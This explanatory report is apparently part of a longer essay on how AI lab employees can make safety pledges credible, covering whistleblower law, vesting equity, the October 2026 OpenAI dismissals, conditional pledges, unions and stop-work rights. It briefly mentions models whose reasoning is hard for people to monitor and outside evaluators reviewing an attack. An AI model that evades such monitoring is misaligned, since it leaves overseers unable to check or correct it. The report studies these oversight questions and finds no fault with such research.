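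In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people. They found that personal traits, workplace conditions and the type of wrongdoing were all more strongly related to people's intention to report than to whether they actually reported. So if a survey found that AI staff with supportive managers were far more willing to report a failed test, giving everyone a supportive manager would probably increase actual reports by less than the survey implied.

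One likely reason is that an imagined hazard is much clearer than a real one. A survey might ask whether you would speak up if your company hid a dangerous test result. At work, you would instead hear that the test was noisy, that another team was looking into it, and that the release was tomorrow.

Participation also falls when employees have more to lose by taking part. The 3,100 signatures on Google's Maven letter were a poor guide to how many employees would strike, since only about a dozen resigned.

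A conditional pledge is weakened more than other kinds when some signatories don't follow through. Suppose 500 researchers promise to stop work together and 200 of them keep working. The other 300 soon find out. Any of them who were willing to stop only if all 500 did then have a good reason to go back, which leaves the rest more exposed.

### What keeping a pledge can cost

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in stages, often over four years. An engineer who receives $2 million in shares vesting evenly over four years and loses the job after 18 months keeps $750,000 worth and forfeits $1.25 million. If the company's value has tripled in the meantime, the forfeited shares are worth $3.75 million. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the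 public within a year, so losing shares before then would be especially painful.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep equity they had already earned, as The Information recounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after journalists exposed the terms. Under that policy, keeping a disclosure pledge could have cost a departing employee most of their savings.

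In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four things:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
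- Companies should let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The companies have met some of these demands. OpenAI had abandoned its non-disparagement terms shortly before the letter appeared. That October, it published its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic added a limit on non-disparagement terms to its safety policy. No leading company appears to have accepted the fourth demand, which matters most to employees whose managers have ignored a warning. The companies' objection is understandable, since an employee who is wrong about the danger could still reveal a valuable secret.

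Confidentiality agreements can also lead cautious employees to say less than the company would allow, even in conversations it has arranged. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees might worry about breaching their contracts when they talk to outside reviewers, and recommends that managers explain exactly what staff may share.

Foreign staff may also have to leave the country if they are dismissed. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American work visa for skilled staff, needs an employer to sponsor it. After losing the job, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. Dismissal is a much greater threat to a junior engineer with children at school than to a well-known researcher, who might easily find a new sponsor.

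People who report wrongdoing often suffer for it later as well. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and finds that whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43–57% of them. Only 13% had reported anonymously. The study covers only people who reported, so it can't show how many others kept quiet because of the likely consequences.

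Finally, employees who resign over safety can lose their influence within the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Two had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI closed the team the week their resignations became public and moved its work into other groups. One of the two, Jan Leike, had complained that the team was short of computing power, so they may have had little influence left to lose. But employees who expect their team to be closed if they leave have a strong reason to stay and accept another compromise.

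In six AI whistleblowing cases where the person's name is public, each whistleblower tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found some change at the company every time. However, these are famous cases, and a complaint that changed nothing is less likely to become famous.

### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. An employee who keeps a pledge is therefore safe only if some specific law covers what they did. For staff in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows:

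| What the employee does | Legal protection from punishment |
|---|---|
| Reports a suspected breach of the law to a manager or a government agency | Yes |
| Refuses to take part in breaking the law | Yes |
| Reports lawful work that could cause a catastrophe | Yes, for staff whose job is to manage such risks |
| Reports lawful work that poses a smaller danger | Usually none |
| Refuses lawful work because it endangers the public | Usually none |
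| Walks out with colleagues over their own working conditions | Yes, though the employer may hire replacements |
| Gives trade secrets to a reporter or an outside researcher | Usually none |

The first two protections come from California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers public and private employees who report violations of any law or regulation, either to the government or to someone inside the company. The law helps only if there is a violation to report, and much of what worries AI staff is lawful.

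SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and partly fills that gap. It protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, object that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a training team who noticed something alarming might not qualify. The warning must go to the authorities or to suitable people within the company, so a post on social media wouldn't count. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, which makes part of the "Right to Warn" letter's second demand compulsory.

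A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold for damage. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would protect a hypothetical employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. The bill is meant to settle such cases.

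Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and Grassley tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and does not appear to have passed since. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. State protections could weaken under a draft federal package, which would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with national rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

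All of this helps people who report a danger, but someone who pledged to refuse dangerous work needs protection for refusing. American safety law sometimes lets workers refuse a task that could soon kill or seriously injure them. An AI engineer who refuses to train a model, though, is usually worried about harm to strangers that may be years away.

There are defensible reasons for the gap. A court can decide whether an order was illegal, but would struggle to judge whether a training method was too dangerous when experts disagree. A general right to refuse anything that seemed dangerous would also make a company hard to manage. Lawmakers have sometimes solved this by naming the specific act that staff may refuse. Since the 1970s, federal law has barred many hospitals that receive government money from punishing doctors and nurses who refuse to take part in abortions. AI staff have no equivalent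 protection, and to get it they would probably have to agree on a similarly short list of things to refuse.

Employees who refuse together have somewhat better protection. The National Labor Relations Act covers private-sector employees who act jointly for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the Act to seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. AI researchers who stopped work over exhausting hours before a release would have a similar case.

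Employees who stopped work because a model might hurt the public would have a harder time claiming protection under the National Labor Relations Act than those who stopped over their own working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, declined to protect nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were concerned about the residents' conditions, not their own. Researchers could argue that a model outside human control would endanger them too, but this argument appears to be untested. The act also excludes supervisors, which could rule out some of the team leaders whose signatures on a pledge would matter most.

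Another problem for refusal pledges is that the act generally doesn't protect partial strikes, in which people stay at work but refuse some of their tasks. A signer who refuses one dangerous project and continues their other work keeps their influence and does the company less damage, but may have less legal protection than one who walks out with colleagues.

Even a good law can be hard to use, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal, and the employee then has to show that it wasn't the real one. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

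### The October dismissals at OpenAI

The same difficulty arose when OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack at the company's invitation. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*.

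The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

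OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details.

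The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from it first. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI blamed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

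No court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have published findings since, and the public evidence fits either account. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it can't describe without revealing more secrets or inviting a lawsuit, or it may have used a leak inquiry to remove three persistent critics. Its record makes some people suspicious. In April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

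A dismissal can frighten other staff whether or not it was justified, because they have to guess what the offence was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dispute, though staff at any company might avoid discussing a personnel matter.

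This is thin evidence of a chilling effect, and most of it comes from people in a dispute with the company. The dismissals hadn't silenced everyone by late November, when Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for her report on Anthropic and OpenAI. But someone willing to talk to a reporter anonymously may still be afraid to put a concern in writing to their own manager. If the dismissals did discourage people, the main effect would be unsent warnings, which outsiders can't count.

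OpenAI did not cut off outside evaluators, as the three had feared it might. Later in October it said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. The dismissed researchers had also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with such groups. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives its staff a clearer rule. They should share information with METR except in certain categories, one of which is model architecture, the subject Balesni and Korbak had been trying to warn about.

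## Ways to make a pledge harder to break or ignore

An employee who keeps a pledge alone may lose their job, and the employer may give the work to someone else. Most proposals for strengthening pledges involve either getting many people to act at once or giving the pledge some authority inside the company.

### A pledge that waits for other signers

In May 2026 an advocate published a draft conditional pledge for AI researchers. Signers would stop work on making models more capable for at least K months once N people at each frontier developer had signed. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research, but would not have to resign. The draft named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. It did not set K or N, and nobody appears to have launched the pledge since.

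The condition protects people from having to stop alone. Someone who would refuse only alongside hundreds of others, which Granovetter would call a high threshold, can sign before anybody has acted. The condition also weakens the excuse that a rival will build the system anyway.

But requiring every company to reach N makes the pledge fragile. Suppose N is 100 and the seven companies have 310, 280, 240, 150, 120, 105 and 60 signers. Nobody stops work, even though 1,265 people have signed, because one company is 40 short. If each company independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would do so is only 21%. If five companies were enough, the chance would be 85%. But two companies could then keep working at full speed, so researchers elsewhere might refuse to sign. The stricter rule also lets any one company block the pledge, since managers who want to keep racing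 need only discourage their own staff from signing. Chinese researchers might find it especially hard to sign, because they could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

The right N also depends on who signs. By the LinkedIn count used for the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, 100 people would be less than 2% of Anthropic's staff, and the company could probably manage without most groups of that size. It would have much more trouble without the 100 people who run its largest training jobs. Organisers could count only people in such roles towards N, but a small group of specialists is easier for an employer to identify.

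Someone also has to check that signers work where they say they do. A code could be sent to each signer's work email address, but the employer can read that mailbox, and the draft identifies no risk-free method. A law firm could instead inspect payslips and publish only the totals, though signers would have to trust it with a list that their employers would want to see. If the checks were weak, a company could have loyal employees sign, wait for the pledge to take effect, and keep training models while its rivals' researchers stopped work.

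Secrecy protects signers before the stoppage, but if their names stay secret once it starts, nobody can tell which signers have stopped work and which have not. The law firm could show signers each other's names on the first day, although this would deter people who never want colleagues to know they signed.

The draft also lets people withdraw, particularly if they change employers. This keeps the count accurate, but it lets bluffers leave just before they would have to act. Suppose a company has 560 signers and N is 500. If 15% withdraw when the stoppage looks imminent, only 476 remain and the stoppage doesn't happen. Organisers could wait for about 590 signatures and then ask everyone to confirm within two weeks. A late withdrawal does less damage than a broken promise, because the other signers hear about it before they stop work.

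People may break even a confirmed promise. Signers of the Free State Project, for example, promised to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, to make the state more libertarian. The project reached that number in February 2016, but by May 2022 its organisers counted only about 6,200 movers, some of whom had moved early. Collecting the signatures had taken more than a decade, and many signers' lives must have changed meanwhile, so a quick campaign that asked for three months off work might do better. Still, organisers who need 500 people to stop work should aim for far more than 500 signatures.

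### What crowdfunding can and can't teach

Economists use the term "assurance contract" for an agreement to contribute only if enough others do. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Backers can't easily back out after that, because the site already has their card details. A researcher's pledge to stop work lacks this safeguard, because nobody can collect the stoppage in advance.

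An assurance contract may also fail because people expect too few others to sign and so see nothing to gain by signing. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract misses its target. People who expect failure then have a reason to sign, and if enough of them do, the contract succeeds and the organiser owes no bonuses. In laboratory experiments, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that such bonuses helped groups reach funding targets.

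The idea works badly for a promise about work. A backer who signs for the bonus still has to pay if the project succeeds, but a researcher could collect the bonus if the pledge failed and keep working if it took effect. With a $2,000 bonus and a 10% chance of the pledge taking effect, this bluff would be worth $1,800 on average. Organisers could deter it by taking a deposit that signers lose if they keep working, but the deposit would have to exceed $18,000. Somebody would also have to decide who had really stopped, which is hard when one experiment can serve both safety and capabilities research. A donor would also have to fund the bonuses, which would total about $2.5 million if one company's pledge fell short in the example with 1,265 signers.

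### Organising as employees

An organisation can negotiate repeatedly, whereas a conditional pledge covers one stoppage. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, who announced it, encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there. The group is too new for outsiders to judge its effect.

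Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise in May 2026. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* calls this a first for a frontier AI company. The voters objected to military uses of their work, but Google's deal with the Pentagon went ahead.

Other technology workers have organised mainly over their own jobs. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), a Meta employee in London said that few colleagues saw a need for a union until Meta began recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models and laid off around 10% of its workforce. The organisers believed they needed 500 members to win recognition.

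*We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026) describes a union contract at the University of California that lets IT staff bargain over how the university deploys AI. The union was expanding to represent 8,400 of these staff. But the university is a public employer that uses AI, and it would lose much less by using AI slowly than OpenAI would by developing it slowly. Belasco also notes that collective bargaining covers only a single-digit percentage of the technology industry.

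A November 2026 essay made a more ambitious case for unions at AI companies. It argued that top researchers are so hard to replace that a company would have to negotiate if even a dozen threatened to leave. The researchers could demand, for example, that outside evaluators get full access by a fixed date. The essay also argued that a union could help executives whom staff already trust. Executives struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside the company can enforce them. Outsiders would have more reason to believe these promises if a union would investigate and protest any broken promise.

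A union might have helped when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, since an organised workforce could at least have demanded an explanation. But a union enforces only the promises its members care about. When OpenAI's staff made their strongest collective threat, their aim was to get Sam Altman reinstated, not to make the company safer.

### How far the law would support a union

The essay is right that American employees don't need a recognised union to have some legal protection. It also suggests that many safety demands are also workplace demands, such as better staffing for safety teams or limits on automating researchers' jobs. This is partly true. In 1978 the Supreme Court held, in *Eastex v. NLRB*, that employees may campaign on matters beyond their own workplace, but said that the protection ends when the link to their interests as employees becomes too weak. It probably covers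 demands about a safety team's staffing, but probably not demands about a model's release date.

Even a recognised union could not force a company to negotiate over everything. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer closing part of its business for purely economic reasons had to bargain over the effects on employees but not over the decision itself. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have to discuss job losses from automated research but could probably decide alone whether to train a particular model.

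The essay concedes that people who strike over a matter unrelated to their working conditions can lose their jobs. But a court would find it hard to order them back to work. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to let an employer use a federal injunction to end a dockworkers' boycott of Soviet cargo, even though the protest was political. Researchers could therefore walk out over catastrophic risk if they were prepared to be dismissed. British law protects strikes only when the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work, so DeepMind's union would have to connect a military contract to its members' own duties.

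The essay's boldest proposal is for unions at different AI companies to make agreements with each other. The Irish Times reports that AI companies fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law. In the essay's example, OpenAI orders its researchers to build a looped transformer that is hard to monitor. Their union could ask Anthropic's union whether it would strike if Anthropic built one, and the two unions could refuse together.

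American competition law treats unions more leniently than companies. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that a union is exempt while it acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement. In 1945, however, it found that a New York electricians' union had lost this protection by working with employers to keep competitors out of the local market. A pact that researchers made on their own would be more likely to be exempt than one their chief executives had quietly requested. The essay acknowledges that its example may be close to the legal limit. No court appears to have ruled on a union agreement about which technology to develop.

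Even a lawful union might not want more safety. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* expects AI staff to want aggressive commercialisation, and compares them with unions in the fossil-fuel industry. Researchers paid in shares have an even stronger financial motive. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* says workers often act over their own safety but much less often over harms that don't affect their work, such as air pollution. Google's Maven protesters did act over such harms, though few of them risked their jobs. The same commenter warns that companies may stop hiring people who seem likely to slow them down.

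A participant in the discussion of *what if ai safety employees unionised* points out that a union lets members make demands while keeping their jobs, whereas people who resign lose all their bargaining power. A union could also object when a company gives unimportant work to someone who refused an order and waits for an excuse to dismiss them. But it would weaken as automation made its members easier to replace.

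### Writing the promise into company rules

OpenAI's staff have persuaded the company to adopt a formal rule at least once. Saunders, who spent three years on the company's alignment teams, recalls the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing severe risks. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at the highest risk level, "Critical". He and several colleagues argued that the company should commit to not releasing models rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment.

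An important weakness of the commitment was that the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the group that advised him. Saunders later resigned, as did many or all of the others who had spoken up. A rule can remain after the people who fought for it leave, but the company then has fewer employees who would notice or object if executives interpreted it loosely.

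A stop-work right would let staff halt work as well as advise against it. Any engineer or evaluator could pause a training run or a test for a few hours, until a reviewer from outside the project decided whether to restart it. During the review, a manager couldn't get around the objection by giving the job to a colleague. No leading AI company appears to have published such a right.

Managers would reasonably worry about false alarms. If 200 people each had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a training run in any month, they would stop it twice a month on average. If each review took six hours, the company would lose 12 hours, or less than 2% of the month. It would lose far more if each mistake halted the run until a committee could meet. Short stops therefore waste little enough time that a company could let everyone make them, but six hours is rarely long enough to establish whether a model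 is safe. A company would probably give fewer people the power to impose a longer delay.

Employees also need to believe that they can use the right safely. Offshore oil crews had stop-work authority before the Macondo disaster and didn't use it. Legal protection for AI staff has large gaps, but a company could fill some of them by contract. For instance, it could promise that anyone dismissed within a year of using the right would keep receiving salary and shares until an outside arbitrator rules on the dismissal. This would cost the company little if it never retaliated, and it would remove much of the financial risk of refusing.

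Evaluators embedded in a company, like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, can help detect broken pledges. A signer's colleagues may not know whether the signer is keeping a pledge, and the public can't tell whether executives are keeping theirs. An evaluator who can read internal records is more likely to find out. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine such records after the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ. But evaluators can't delay a release unless the company gives them that power, and the company can restrict what they see or end the arrangement.

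A pledge would still be useful alongside all these controls, because they depend on people using them. An evaluator with access to a million documents needs somebody to explain which ones matter. Staff could promise to answer evaluators' questions fully, to tell them when they were asking the wrong questions, and to use a stop-work right in specific circumstances. A company can quickly repeal its own rule, but employees who have personally promised to follow it would still have a reason to do so.

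### Whether pledges get in the way of laws

Some critics worry that politicians who see engineers restraining themselves will decide that no law is needed. Experiments published in 2019 provide good evidence of a similar effect with companies. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

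Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on employee pledges, and the effect may depend on the kind of pledge. A promise to follow careful procedures could reassure a politician, while a conditional promise to stop work would be more alarming, since people don't usually threaten to stop working for a company that has its risks under control. Company promises, such as the voluntary White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, are probably a more tempting substitute for legislation than employee pledges.

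Another criticism is that pledges move responsibility from executives to staff. This worry is reasonable given the blame that fell on the Macondo crew, though no AI case has tested it. Staff could state in a pledge that executives remain responsible for schedules, staffing and release decisions, but this would probably help only a little with public opinion.

Supporters reply that voluntary action can help prepare for rules. Gold reports that when John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he said he wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A law that halted training would have to define a halt and specify how inspectors could verify it. People who had attempted a three-month stoppage would know more about both problems. Wiblin also argues that events are moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

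If employees are right that they influenced OpenAI's support for state bills, that support is some evidence that staff can make regulation more likely. Their influence can also strain a company's relations with government. Officials in Washington have grown frustrated with companies that oppose a proposal and later support it, and a source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

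Staff may be most useful when their employer is helping to write the rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or obtain independent evaluations. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to object, and thought the policy team would probably improve the bill if employees kept up the pressure. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state powers, but it isn't clear how much its own staff contributed to that decision.

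The proposal for a conditional pledge suggested that even a failure could strengthen the case for regulation, because if hardly anyone signed, nobody could credibly claim that researchers would stop the industry from going too far. But an executive could just as easily present the low number as proof that researchers weren't worried.

The best historical example shows that a voluntary halt can lead to binding rules, but that those rules may not cover private companies. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their colleagues largely complied. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. Congress then considered several bills that would have extended the rules to private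 companies, but many scientists lobbied against them, and none became law.
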